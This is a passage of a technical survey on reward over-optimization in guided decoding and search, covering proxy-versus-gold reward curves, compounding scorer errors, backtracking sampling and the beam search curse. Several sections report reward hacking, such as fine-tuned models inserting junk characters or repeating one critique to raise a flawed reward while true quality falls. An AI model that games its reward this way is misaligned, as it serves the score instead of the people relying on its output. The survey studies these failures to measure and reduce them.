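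Errors can be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than in a normal distribution. Take 1,000 equally likely candidates whose true rewards are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer is right about all of them except one mediocre candidate, with a true reward of 0, which it overrates by 10. Expected true reward climbs to 0.45 near λ = 0.55. By λ = 1 it has dropped to 0.07, because the overrated candidate has 93% of the probability. Without that single error it would have reached 1. The candidate is no worse than average, but guidance has made the alternatives better than average, so its takeover is a loss. True reward returns to where it started and does not go below it. (How well a KL penalty copes with heavy-tailed error is a matter for a later section.)

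The outcome is worse when the errors concentrate on improbable tokens, most of which are bad. The worthless rare token in the previous section pulled the true expected value far below its unguided level. These errors are easy to miss in testing because a token that the base model writes once in a hundred times hardly affects the scorer's accuracy on ordinary text. A strong guidance weight then makes that token the most common one.

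The third route is a quality that the scorer ignores. Let x be the length of an answer, in standard deviations above the average, and suppose the score is simply x. The true reward is x − x²/4, so extra length helps at first and later becomes a burden. At a weight of λ the average length rises by λ, and the true reward changes by

λ − λ²/4

True quality peaks at λ = 2, returns to its starting level at λ = 4 and keeps falling, while the score rises linearly. Fluency can follow the same pattern if adding a few cheerful words does no harm but adding many ruins the sentence. This scorer looks excellent at low weights, so success with weak guidance is poor evidence that strong guidance is safe.

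### Measuring over-optimization

Gao and colleagues made the founding measurement. They needed too many judgments to pay human raters, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 10% of which they kept for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimized a language model against each proxy with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

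The proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, these curves fitted it well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. This form was chosen using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

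They interpret α as reflecting ordinary noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy, and attribute β mostly to text outside the proxy's training distribution. The length example above gives this reading some support. Its true reward, written in terms of d, is √2·d − d²/2, which is the best-of-n form with α = √2 and β = 1/2. A simple quadratic penalty on a quality the proxy ignores is therefore enough to produce the curve, though this doesn't prove that such a penalty produced it in the experiment.

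Larger proxies had smaller values of β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar result, so the location of a peak in nats can't be carried over from one method to another. The study did not test guided decoding, and it lists GeDi-style steering as future work. Its design also leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

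### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning curve also applies to methods that fine-tune on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With quality judged by GPT-4, the curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Smaller models, and models held closer to the starting point, relied more on length. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off but did not stop over-optimization, which suggests that length is only one of the features that optimization can exploit.

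*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines reward hacking for methods that guide a model without changing its weights, and derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect proxy too strongly must lower the true reward.

The main revision concerns training data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons, M. Aouad and colleagues derive one in a simplified model where true rewards are independent normal draws. The largest possible gain is

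σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is what a perfect scorer achieved in the Gaussian calculation above. The part with M reflects the limits of the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of that many normal draws is only so far above the average. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by a factor of about 1.4.

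The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They tested best-of-n and exponential tilting, which reweights a pool of finished responses by exp(λ × score). Tilting is the closest of these experiments to guided decoding, although it works on whole responses. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57% for one in M. The returns to more data clearly diminish fast, but the exact formula is less certain. The bound is a ceiling on what the best use of the data can achieve, so it does not describe how gold reward falls when λ is raised too far.

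### Cases from guided decoding

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment*, documented the effect with ARGS itself. They guided the model Qwen3-8B at weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with unguided ones. At 0.5 they saw no exploitation. At higher weights the average reward kept rising, but the share of guided answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%.

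Two details help identify the error. First, the method adds an end-of-text marker to every fragment before scoring it, so a reward model trained on finished answers must rate many answers that stop mid-sentence. Second, when Wang and colleagues capped each token's score at 2, reward was lower but exploitation did not appear even at the higher weights. This points to overestimates at the top of the scale, although a cap also weakens guidance, so a lower λ might have given some of the same benefit.

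In over-steering, unlike exploitation, the measured reward falls as the text degenerates. At any single step, a higher weight can't lower the expected score of the next fragment, so if the finished text scores worse, the fragment scores no longer predict the score of the whole. Rashid and colleagues saw a similar drop on summaries with ten candidate tokens per step, when raising the weight from 2.0 to 2.5 reduced average reward from 3.88 to 2.65. With fifteen candidates, the same change increased it from 2.21 to 2.88, so the turning point doesn't depend on the weight alone.

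A learned value function can fail at even smaller guidance weights. Wang and colleagues saw reward fall at such weights when they used controlled decoding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Switching to a different reward model removed the steep drop but brought a gain of only 0.06, and doubling the training data didn't help. ARGS improved on the unguided model in the same setting. Wang and colleagues suspect that the value function was trained on responses too different from those it scored in testing. If so, the failure came from scoring unfamiliar text, and it is evidence against assuming that a scorer trained to look ahead is safer than one trained on finished answers.

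The clearest examples of text that exploits a flawed scorer are the "What???????" reply and the potato passage from the first section, which were guided by word-list scorers that did not measure fluency. The repetitive answer about gloves is harder to diagnose because its scorer was a learned reward model, which outputs a score without an explanation.

Fine-tuning produces similar text, which suggests that the scorer matters more than the method of optimization. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model trained on its own judgments of its stories began inserting junk characters into otherwise normal sentences. In one story, a few underscores and symbols interrupt a sentence after the words "had covered small-town oddities for". The model's repetition score also rose from 11.5 to 13.6. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for critiques resembling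 human ones learned to repeat the same critique. Its reward for critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

A better scorer would not prevent all the damage from strong guidance. Diffusion models generate images and other data by removing noise in many small steps. Most guidance methods for them estimate the effect of the reward from a limited number of samples at each step. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) proves, for Gaussian distributions, that this estimate alone can push samples too far towards high reward, even when the reward has no flaw. Guided text decoding also relies on an approximate score at every step, so some of the damage that people blame on the reward model may come from the approximation.

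## Why do small scoring errors grow as the text gets longer?

Guided decoding uses the scorer at every token, so an error that always favours the same kind of token is repeated at each step. Over a few hundred tokens, a scorer that is never wrong by more than 20% can pull the text well away from its target. Rohatgi and colleagues show how this happens with two examples simple enough to work out by hand.

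V is the factor by which guidance multiplies a candidate's base probability, which was exp(λ × score) in the earlier sections. The ideal V is the average of exp(λ × reward) over the base model's completions. When a finished text either passes or fails, the ideal V is the chance of success.

### A harmless token, slightly overrated

In the first example, the base model writes a, b or c with equal probability at every step, and a text passes if it contains no c. The ideal V is zero for any text containing c and is the same whether the next letter is a or b, so correct guidance picks a and b with probability 1/2 each. Suppose the scorer overrates every text ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε and scores all other texts correctly. The probability of a at each step then becomes (1 + ε)/(2 + ε).

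With ε = 0.2, the probability of an a is 0.545, so a guided text of 400 tokens contains about 218 a's on average instead of the correct 200. The standard deviation of the count is 10, so this excess is nearly two standard deviations.

| Tokens | Correct number of a's | Guided number of a's | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 13.6 | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 50 | 54.5 | 5 | 0.35 |
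| 400 | 200 | 218 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 873 | 20 | 0.93 |

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length H, while chance variation in the count grows only with √H, so the distance grows like ε√H until it nears 1.

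Each score is off by at most 20%, however long the text, but the errors multiply. A text with 218 a's gets the 20% bonus 218 times, and a text with 200 a's gets it 200 times. Guidance therefore makes the first text 1.2¹⁸, or about 27, times as likely as the second, when the two should be equally likely.

All of these texts still pass, so the harm is overuse of an acceptable token, which in prose might be a pet phrase, rather than a collapse into nonsense. This overuse depends on the error being systematic. If the scorer randomly overrated token a after some prefixes and token b after others, the count would stay near 200, although individual texts would still be too likely or too unlikely.

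### A score that arrives one token late

The second example needs no bias towards any token. The base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward is the share of 1s, and λ equals H, so λ × reward is the number of 1s. With correct guidance, the model writes a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. But the scorer gives each text the value that would be correct without its last token.

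Such a score is never wrong by more than a factor of 2. But all the candidates for the next token extend the same text, so they all get the same score, and renormalising cancels it. The output is 50% 1s, as it would be without guidance. Its KL divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per token, or 48 nats over 400 tokens.

Trained scorers can develop this fault. Rohatgi and colleagues set up a task in which the right choice at certain positions depended on whether the sum of several earlier tokens was odd or even, a rule that is very hard for neural networks to learn. One position later, the text revealed the answer. The scorers learned to judge the text at these later positions much sooner than at the earlier ones, so for a long stretch of training they recognised mistakes only after the fact. That information is useful, but ordinary guided decoding can't act on it because it never removes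 a token.

### When errors do not compound

Both scorers fail a simple test. The true value of a text equals the average value one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

V(text) = Σ π_ref(z) V(text + z)

In the first example with ε = 0.2, the average score one token later is 10% above the score of a text ending in b and 8% below the score of a text ending in a.

A scorer that passes this test everywhere is the exact value function for some reward, though perhaps not the intended one. Guided decoding then samples exactly from the distribution for that reward, so the error does not grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if no score from such a scorer is wrong by more than a factor of κ, the total variation distance from the target is at most √(2 log κ), which is 0.2 for κ = 1.02. Without consistency, their bound is H times as large.

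One way to make a scorer consistent is to build it from a second language model, multiplying V at each token by the ratio of the second model's probability to the base model's. The scorer then passes the consistency test because the second model's probabilities sum to 1, and guided decoding reproduces the second model. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that such implicit scorers guide individual tokens better than scorers trained by regression, though they may be harder to learn. Consistency is guaranteed at a weight of 1, but increasing the weight raises the ratio to a power λ, which generally makes the scorer inconsistent because the average of a power is not the power of the average.

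*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) measures the inconsistency between each score and the average score one token later. If the two are always within a factor of 1 + ε of each other, the distance from the target after t steps is at most 2tε. For a text of 400 tokens, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.1%. The paper also constructs worst cases in which every method needs a number of steps that grows like (1 + ε) to the power 2H/3, where H is the length of the text in tokens. Over 400 tokens, that is a factor of about 14 for an inconsistency of 1% and about 10¹¹ for 10%. Ordinary text may be much easier than these cases.

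### A higher weight enlarges every error

When a score is too high by δ, guidance multiplies the token's probability by an extra exp(λδ). This factor is the 1 + ε from the first example, so ε grows with the guidance weight λ even though the scorer hasn't changed. The table shows the effect for two equally good tokens, one of which the scorer overrates by 0.05, in a text of 400 tokens.

| λ | Error factor per token | Uses of the overrated token (200 is right) | Standard deviations off |
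|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 205 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 210 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 225 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 249 | 4.9 |

For small errors, the drift in standard deviations is λδ√H/2. Doubling the weight λ therefore increases the drift as much as quadrupling the length H, and a weight that looks safe on short replies may not be safe on long ones.

A theorem in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) bounds the total variation distance from the target by e^(2B)/2 times the square root of the summed squared errors, where B is the largest possible reward times the guidance weight. If the error is the same at every step, the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps. The factor e^(2B)/2 is 3.7 for B = 1 and about 200 for B = 3. Since total variation distance never exceeds 1, the bound quickly becomes uninformative as the weight rises. This doesn't mean that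 the text gets worse equally quickly.

### Prefixes outside the training data

Although we have treated ε as fixed so far, in practice it probably rises as the text gets longer. Each guided token becomes part of the prefix for the next decision, and prefix scorers are usually trained on text that the base model generated without guidance. A token that the base model would rarely choose therefore creates a prefix that is rare in the scorer's training data, and such prefixes are also rare in the base model's training data. Both then score the next token less reliably, which makes another odd choice more likely.

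Rohatgi and colleagues give an extreme case, shown here with a text of 40 coin tosses. Only texts that begin with twenty 0s get any reward, and one of them, with a secret second half, should get as much probability as all the others together. The scorer is right about the first half, but its scores for the second half don't depend on the secret. The base model begins with twenty 0s about once in a million texts, so the scorer's average error on the base model's own texts is about one in a million. Correct guidance leads to the texts that begin with twenty 0s, where the scores don't distinguish the best one from a million others. No decoding method can make up for this if it has only the base model and that scorer.

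A base model's failures on unusual prefixes are easier to measure. For another experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of correctly nested brackets, 80% of them square. The model completed typical openings almost perfectly, but from one opening made up only of round brackets, it produced a correct string 2.8% of the time. They had picked an opening on which the model did badly, so the figure is closer to a worst case than an average.

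A scorer's training labels can also come from a different model than the one it guides. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Frontier* that a scorer for mathematical reasoning may rate a half-finished solution highly because the stronger model used to produce its labels could finish it, even if the model in use can't.

These results support each step in the feedback loop separately. They don't measure a scorer's error token by token as the guidance weight rises, so the existence of the full loop and its speed are still inferences.

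### Repetition feeds on itself

Repetition is the best-studied case of a language model's output making its next step worse. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a 750-million-parameter model sentences from books and Wikipedia, as well as strings of random tokens, each repeated up to 100 times in a row. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. Token probability kept rising with further repeats, then levelled off. It rose faster and higher for sentences that started out more probable.

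The effect occurs in large models as well as small ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports it in every model tested, including Meta's OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, and finds that even one repeated token is enough to start it. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), the experimenters inserted the word "purple" into the output of two speech models. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models produced it over the next 20 seconds. In one of the models, loops that arose without insertions grew out of a word the model was already producing, and that word began to appear more often before the loop set in.

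Sampling weakens the tendency of repeated tokens to become more probable. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) found that when GPT2-XL wrote freely with greedy decoding, 44% of tokens came back with a higher probability than at their previous appearance, compared with 24% with top-k sampling and 18% with nucleus sampling. For runs of four tokens, the gap was much wider, with figures of 38%, 5% and 2%. A loop also keeps going more reliably than it restarts after a break. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) found that a word's probability rises steadily with repetition only if the word is predicted immediately after the repeated block. Inside a new sentence, its probability peaked early and then fell as the number of copies grew, in all 13 models tested.

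None of these experiments used a scorer, so their bearing on guided text is indirect. The argument is that the effects of guidance and repetition multiply. Take a word that guidance makes 20 times as likely relative to the alternatives, and suppose that repetition raises its base probability from 1% to 5% and then to 20%. Its guided probability goes from 17% to 51% to 83%. Guidance introduces the word, and the base model's tendency to repeat itself then causes much of the later repetition. The potato passage in the first section, with its repeated "experiment", fits this pattern. But a scorer that rewards every occurrence of a word would cause repetition even if the base model had no such tendency, and the passage doesn't show how much each contributed. Self-reinforcement may also be weaker under strong guidance, because Xu and colleagues found less of it in sentences to which the model assigned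 low probability, and strongly guided text is often unlikely under the base model.

### Deleting tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It adds one option to every step, which is to delete the last token. The program draws one of the options in proportion to these weights:

write token z: π_ref(z) × V(text + z)

delete the last token: V(text)

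With a consistent scorer, the weights for writing add up to V(text), so the chance of deletion is one half. If the continuations look worse than expected from the text's own score, deletion becomes more likely. In the late-scorer example, VGB deletes a 0 with probability 0.65 and a 1 with probability 0.41, so the late information does affect the result.

The reason this works is a matter of bookkeeping. In the long run, the program moves from any text to a version one token longer exactly as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to the longer text's base probability times its score. A finished text has only one neighbour, the same text without its last token. The program therefore visits finished texts in proportion to their base probability times their final score. If that final score is the true reward, the proportions are exactly right, and errors in the scores of unfinished texts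 affect only the time it takes to get there. (Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum used a random walk of this kind in 1989 to turn approximate counting into nearly exact sampling.)

VGB needs on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps for a text of H tokens if every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and the program can check the true reward at the end. Because VGB may stop at an unfinished text, the guarantee requires about H reruns. This raises the total to order H³, which a known modification reduces to H². For a text of 400 tokens, H² is 160,000, while ordinary guidance takes 400 steps. The bound is consistent with the exponential running times in Zhu and Lu's worst cases, where an inconsistency of 1% per token can build up over 400 tokens to a 53-fold error in the earliest scores, making (1 + ε)⁴ about 8 million.

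Without the true reward, VGB can't reach the target exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it still gives most of the texts the target favours at least on the order of 1/H of their probability under the target. This guarantee requires the scorer to be accurate on average over the target's texts, and accuracy on the base model's texts is not enough.

The bracket task shows what the extra steps can buy. Each method completed the difficult opening 3,000 times.

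| Method | Correct | Different correct answers | Steps per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Ordinary guided sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 candidates at every token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |

Taking the best of eight was more accurate than VGB and used less computation, but it kept producing the same 18 answers. Adding momentum to VGB makes the program less likely to reverse direction, and this cut the computation by a factor of five. In a separate test, however, VGB with momentum matched the target distribution no better than ordinary guidance, while plain VGB came closer than ordinary guidance on all twelve openings tried. Deletion can help well before the end of a text, because ordinary guidance most often made its first mistake at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 tokens,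 and the average score dropped soon afterwards.

The gains were smaller on natural language and code. When a half-billion-parameter model wrote Python test cases, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of list lengths from 92 to 70 but made no clear difference to the types of object or the share of distinct answers. Its accuracy advantage on this task disappeared when the scorer used only the model's internal state at the last token instead of an average over the text.

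The same model also wrote 32-token sentences without the letter e, which it managed unaided in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The scorer simply checked for the letter. Ordinary guidance produced a story about someone who "wants to buy two hamburgars". Once the text reaches "hamburg", the natural ending breaks the rule, and a program that can't delete has to misspell the word or force some other ending. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated VGB's sentences more coherent across a wide range of settings. VGB's lead in log-probability per token widened as the sentences grew from 8 to 32 tokens, as we would expect if errors compound, although the judge's preference stopped growing at 16 tokens. No text in these experiments was much longer than 32 tokens, so they don't show whether VGB is practical at several hundred, where compounding should do the most harm and deletion takes the most computation.

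Other methods correct errors without deleting one token at a time. Zhu and Lu's method generates whole guided texts and accepts or rejects each one by comparing it with the previous one. It has cubic complexity, like VGB, but doesn't require knowing the size of the scorer's errors in advance. Tran and colleagues keep earlier partial solutions in a pool, so a search that has followed an overrated step can return to one it passed over. In one comparison on four sets of mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the pool raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 53.8% with about the same number of generated tokens.

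## Does searching more widely make the text worse?

A wider search finds text that scores higher, but that text is not always better. On reasoning problems, accuracy has kept rising as the search widens with the best scorers, but has stayed flat or fallen with weak ones. A decoding program can widen its search by scoring more candidate tokens at each step, keeping more beams, or choosing more often between shorter blocks of text. Using shorter blocks can move the text furthest from the base model.

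### Large beams without a scorer

The problem with wide search predates guided decoding. Unguided beam search looks for the text to which the language model assigns the highest probability. It was the standard method in machine translation when researchers noticed that adding beams could make the output worse.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) show that a wider search can make open-ended writing worse. They had GPT-2 continue a news story about unicorns that speak English. With 32 beams, the model kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With 64 or more, it stopped before writing anything.

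They also generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. With 16 beams, 29% of the passages ended in a loop, meaning a phrase that occurs at least three times in a row, compared with 0.3% of human-written passages. The 16-beam passages had a perplexity of 1.5, against 12.4 for human text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a value of 1.5 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 1.5 equally likely options. Greedy search looped in 74% of passages, so extra beams reduced looping, but largely because they produced shorter texts.

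Holtzman and colleagues argue that beam search's poor text is not the result of missing better text that was also more probable. Human text is much less probable under the model than what beam search already finds, so a perfect search would move further away from human text.

In translation, the source sentence limits what the output can be, so moderate beams do little harm. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) translated 1,000 English sentences into French and measured BLEU, the overlap with a reference translation. BLEU was 36.4 with 5 beams and 36.3 with 10, then fell to 32.8 with 100 and 14.7 with 500. Translation researchers call this decline the beam search curse. Exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable translation, does even worse. In a 2019 experiment by Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne, cited by Meister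 and colleagues, it returned an empty translation for more than half of the sentences.

A wide search can return an empty translation that a narrow search would drop. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, so the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the text before the first word, the empty translation is more probable. A search with 5 beams drops it at the first step, because at least five opening words are more likely. A search with 500 beams can keep it to the end.

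Meister and colleagues fixed most of this by keeping the search wide and adding penalties to the objective that discourage very improbable tokens. One penalty sums the squares of the tokens' negative log-probabilities, which gives 48 for the single step of the empty translation and 2.5 for all twenty steps of the good one. With their best objective, BLEU at 500 beams was 36.35, about the same as ordinary beam search achieves with 5. The problem was therefore a flaw in the objective, which narrow search had hidden. Guided decoding adds a score to that objective, so a wide search can also find text that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

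### More candidate tokens

Raising k, the number of tokens that the scorer compares at each step, adds tokens to which the base model assigns lower probabilities. In the earlier three-token example, the rare token has a base probability of 0.01 and the highest score. With a guidance weight of 10 and k = 2, the scorer does not evaluate that token, and the expected value is 0.15. With k = 3, the expected value is 0.99 if the rare token's score is right and 0.002 if the score is wrong and the token is worthless.

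At a weight of 1, the same change in k would give the rare token only 2.5% of the probability. The effect of k therefore depends on λ, so the comparisons of k by Deng and Raffel and by Khanov and colleagues belong with the sweeps of λ in a later section.

### The best of many noisy scores

Every extra candidate is another chance for the scorer to make a large mistake. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast this risk grows. In the paper's model, only one of n candidates is right, and it is better than the others by Δ. The scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each score.

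On average, the right candidate's score is Δ above that of a wrong one. But to be selected, it has to beat the luckiest of n − 1 wrong candidates. The chance that normal noise exceeds a level t falls roughly like exp(−t²/2σ²). Among n − 1 draws, the largest should be near the level that about one draw in n − 1 exceeds, so

(n − 1) × exp(−t²/2σ²) = 1

t = σ√(2 log(n − 1))

This is the selection bias, the bonus that the best wrong candidate gets from luck alone. It stays below Δ as long as

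n < 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

| Δ/σ | Limit on n from the formula | Limit on n using the exact average maximum | Widest beam under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | about 440 | 9 |

The last column is based on Dalal and colleagues' search, in which each of k beams produces k continuations, so a width of k means k² candidates. The table includes the third column because the square-root formula overstates the bonus in small pools. The best of seven normal draws averages 1.35σ above the mean, but the formula gives 1.97σ. Either way, the limit grows very quickly as the scorer improves, so a small reduction in noise can make a much wider search worthwhile.

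Dalal and colleagues' model doesn't quite imply that searching beyond the limit does harm, although they expect accuracy to degrade there. The table below gives the chance of ending up with a right candidate when Δ = σ, first with exactly one right candidate in the pool and then with each candidate having a one-in-four chance of being right.

| Candidates | One right: random pick | One right: highest score | One in four right: random pick | One in four right: highest score |
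|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 25% | 45% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 25% | 64% |

If the pool contains only one right candidate, the scorer succeeds less often as the pool grows, but only because that candidate is harder to find. The scorer still does four times as well as chance. When candidates are independent samples from the same language model, as they are in the paper's experiments, a larger pool should contain more right ones, and noise raises some of their scores too. A higher score is then always better evidence that a candidate is right, so accuracy rises with width. As with the guidance weight, accuracy would fall only if the scorer's errors favoured bad text or its noise had heavier tails.

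### What happened at widths of up to four

Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote the answers one reasoning step (roughly a paragraph) at a time. One scorer was the perplexity of the whole text so far under the model that wrote it, where lower is better. The other was a process reward model, which estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

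| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

At width 1 the program makes no selection, so the two scorers have the same baseline. At width 4, Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral lost 3.9 with perplexity scoring, while the process reward model added 3.4 to 8.9 points. The difference between the scorers is better supported than the two declines, because the standard errors at width 4 with perplexity scoring were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral.

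The results fit the claim that a scorer's quality determines how wide a search can usefully be. They are a weaker test of the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ and instead took the limits for the two scorers (a width of 1 for perplexity, at least 4 for the process reward model) from the accuracy figures. They also did not observe the decline they predict for the better scorer. Width 4 already took about a week on one GPU for each subject and random seed.

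On biology questions with Mistral, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections. In one, a wrong path beat the right one by 0.009. Such near-ties show that perplexity often can't separate good steps from bad, but they don't explain a drop in accuracy, because choosing at random would leave accuracy where it was at width 1. If the declines are real, perplexity scoring probably favors something bad consistently. An obvious possibility is that it favors predictable steps that add little to the solution, given what Holtzman and colleagues found in text that a search had selected for its probability.

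Dalal and colleagues also looked at 25 questions that the single sample got right and the wide search got wrong. The wrong answer consistently had the higher score. But a wide search usually finds higher-scoring text whether the answer is right or wrong, so this result is less informative than it may seem.

A newer experiment by Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, goes further in one direction. They kept 4 beams and let each produce 4, 8 or 12 continuations, which gives 16, 32 or 48 candidates per step. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, and scorers built on the same 4-billion-parameter model but trained in different ways ranked them. These are the percentages of right answers on 500 competition problems from the MATH set:

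| Scorer | 16 candidates | 32 candidates | 48 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their new scorer | 76.0 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained on final outcomes only | 73.1 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| Trained partly on its own confident guesses | 68.2 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| Trained on a small set of step labels | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.4 |

Accuracy with the best scorer was still rising at 48 candidates on both sets of problems. Accuracy didn't improve on either set with the weakest scorer. In a separate test on the same 500 problems, the small model got 65.8% right with one sample and no search, so searching with the weakest scorer may have been worse than not searching.

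Both experiments compare whole reasoning steps, so they provide little direct evidence about tokens. Unlike two candidate paragraphs, which can differ in whether the argument works, two candidate tokens often barely differ in where the text will end up. This makes Δ small, but there is no reason to expect σ to shrink with it.

### Why repeated sampling can overtake search

Adding more beams may also be a poor use of extra computation. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared guided search with generating b solutions independently. Their search keeps b partial solutions, extends each in eight ways and uses a scorer to choose the best b of the results. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions is right.

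Search was well ahead with one solution, but with 32 it was behind on every benchmark tested, even though it generated about eight times as many steps. The table shows search's lead on the MATH problems, in percentage points, at each official difficulty level. These results are for the model DeepSeekMath and a scorer trained to predict the chance of reaching the right answer.

| Difficulty | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
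|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |

With a process reward model as the scorer, the deficit at 32 solutions was larger, between 12 and 44 points. It also grew when the scorer's training data included no problems of the tested difficulty. Search therefore does worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, where people most want to use it.

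Coverage under search still rose with b, but more slowly than under repeated sampling. Adding candidates while keeping 8 beams brought no improvement and in some cases a decline.

Yu and colleagues attribute 77% to 89% of the failures in a search with 8 beams and 64 candidates to the scorer dropping every workable partial solution at some step. By their lenient standard, a partial solution was workable if any of 4 or 16 sampled continuations reached the right answer. The search was more likely to keep a workable one when it chose at random, in proportion to a softmax of the scores, instead of always taking the top 8. The improvement was about 2 points on grade-school problems and up to 12 on competition problems of an unfamiliar difficulty. These gains are in the success rate of single selections, and Yu and colleagues did not report how many more problems the change would solve.

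Coverage rewards variety, and 32 independent attempts can vary more than beams that descend from the same early step and share its mistakes. A program that has to return a single answer can't use that variety unless it can recognise the right solution, and search had its biggest advantage when only one answer was returned. So the finding shows that a wide search with an imperfect scorer throws away good options that plain sampling would have kept, not that it makes the returned text worse.

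### Beams over a model tuned on preferences

For ordinary prose, the most direct evidence on beam search comes from language models already trained to incorporate the reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In theory, the tuned model's distribution is the tilted distribution for whole responses, so its most probable text has the highest sum of base log-probability and weighted reward. Greedy guided decoding also aims for the highest sum, but one token at a time.

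A 2.8-billion-parameter model tuned to summarise Reddit posts wrote summaries of 256 posts, and GPT-4 compared them with the summaries human raters had preferred. Going from 1 beam to 5 raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15%. With more than 5 beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the added length probably didn't cause the fall.

A second model, with 6 billion parameters and tuned by reinforcement learning, got worse at a smaller search width than the first. Two beams raised the win rate and shortened the summaries, but with 5 or 7 beams the win rate dropped and the summaries became much longer.

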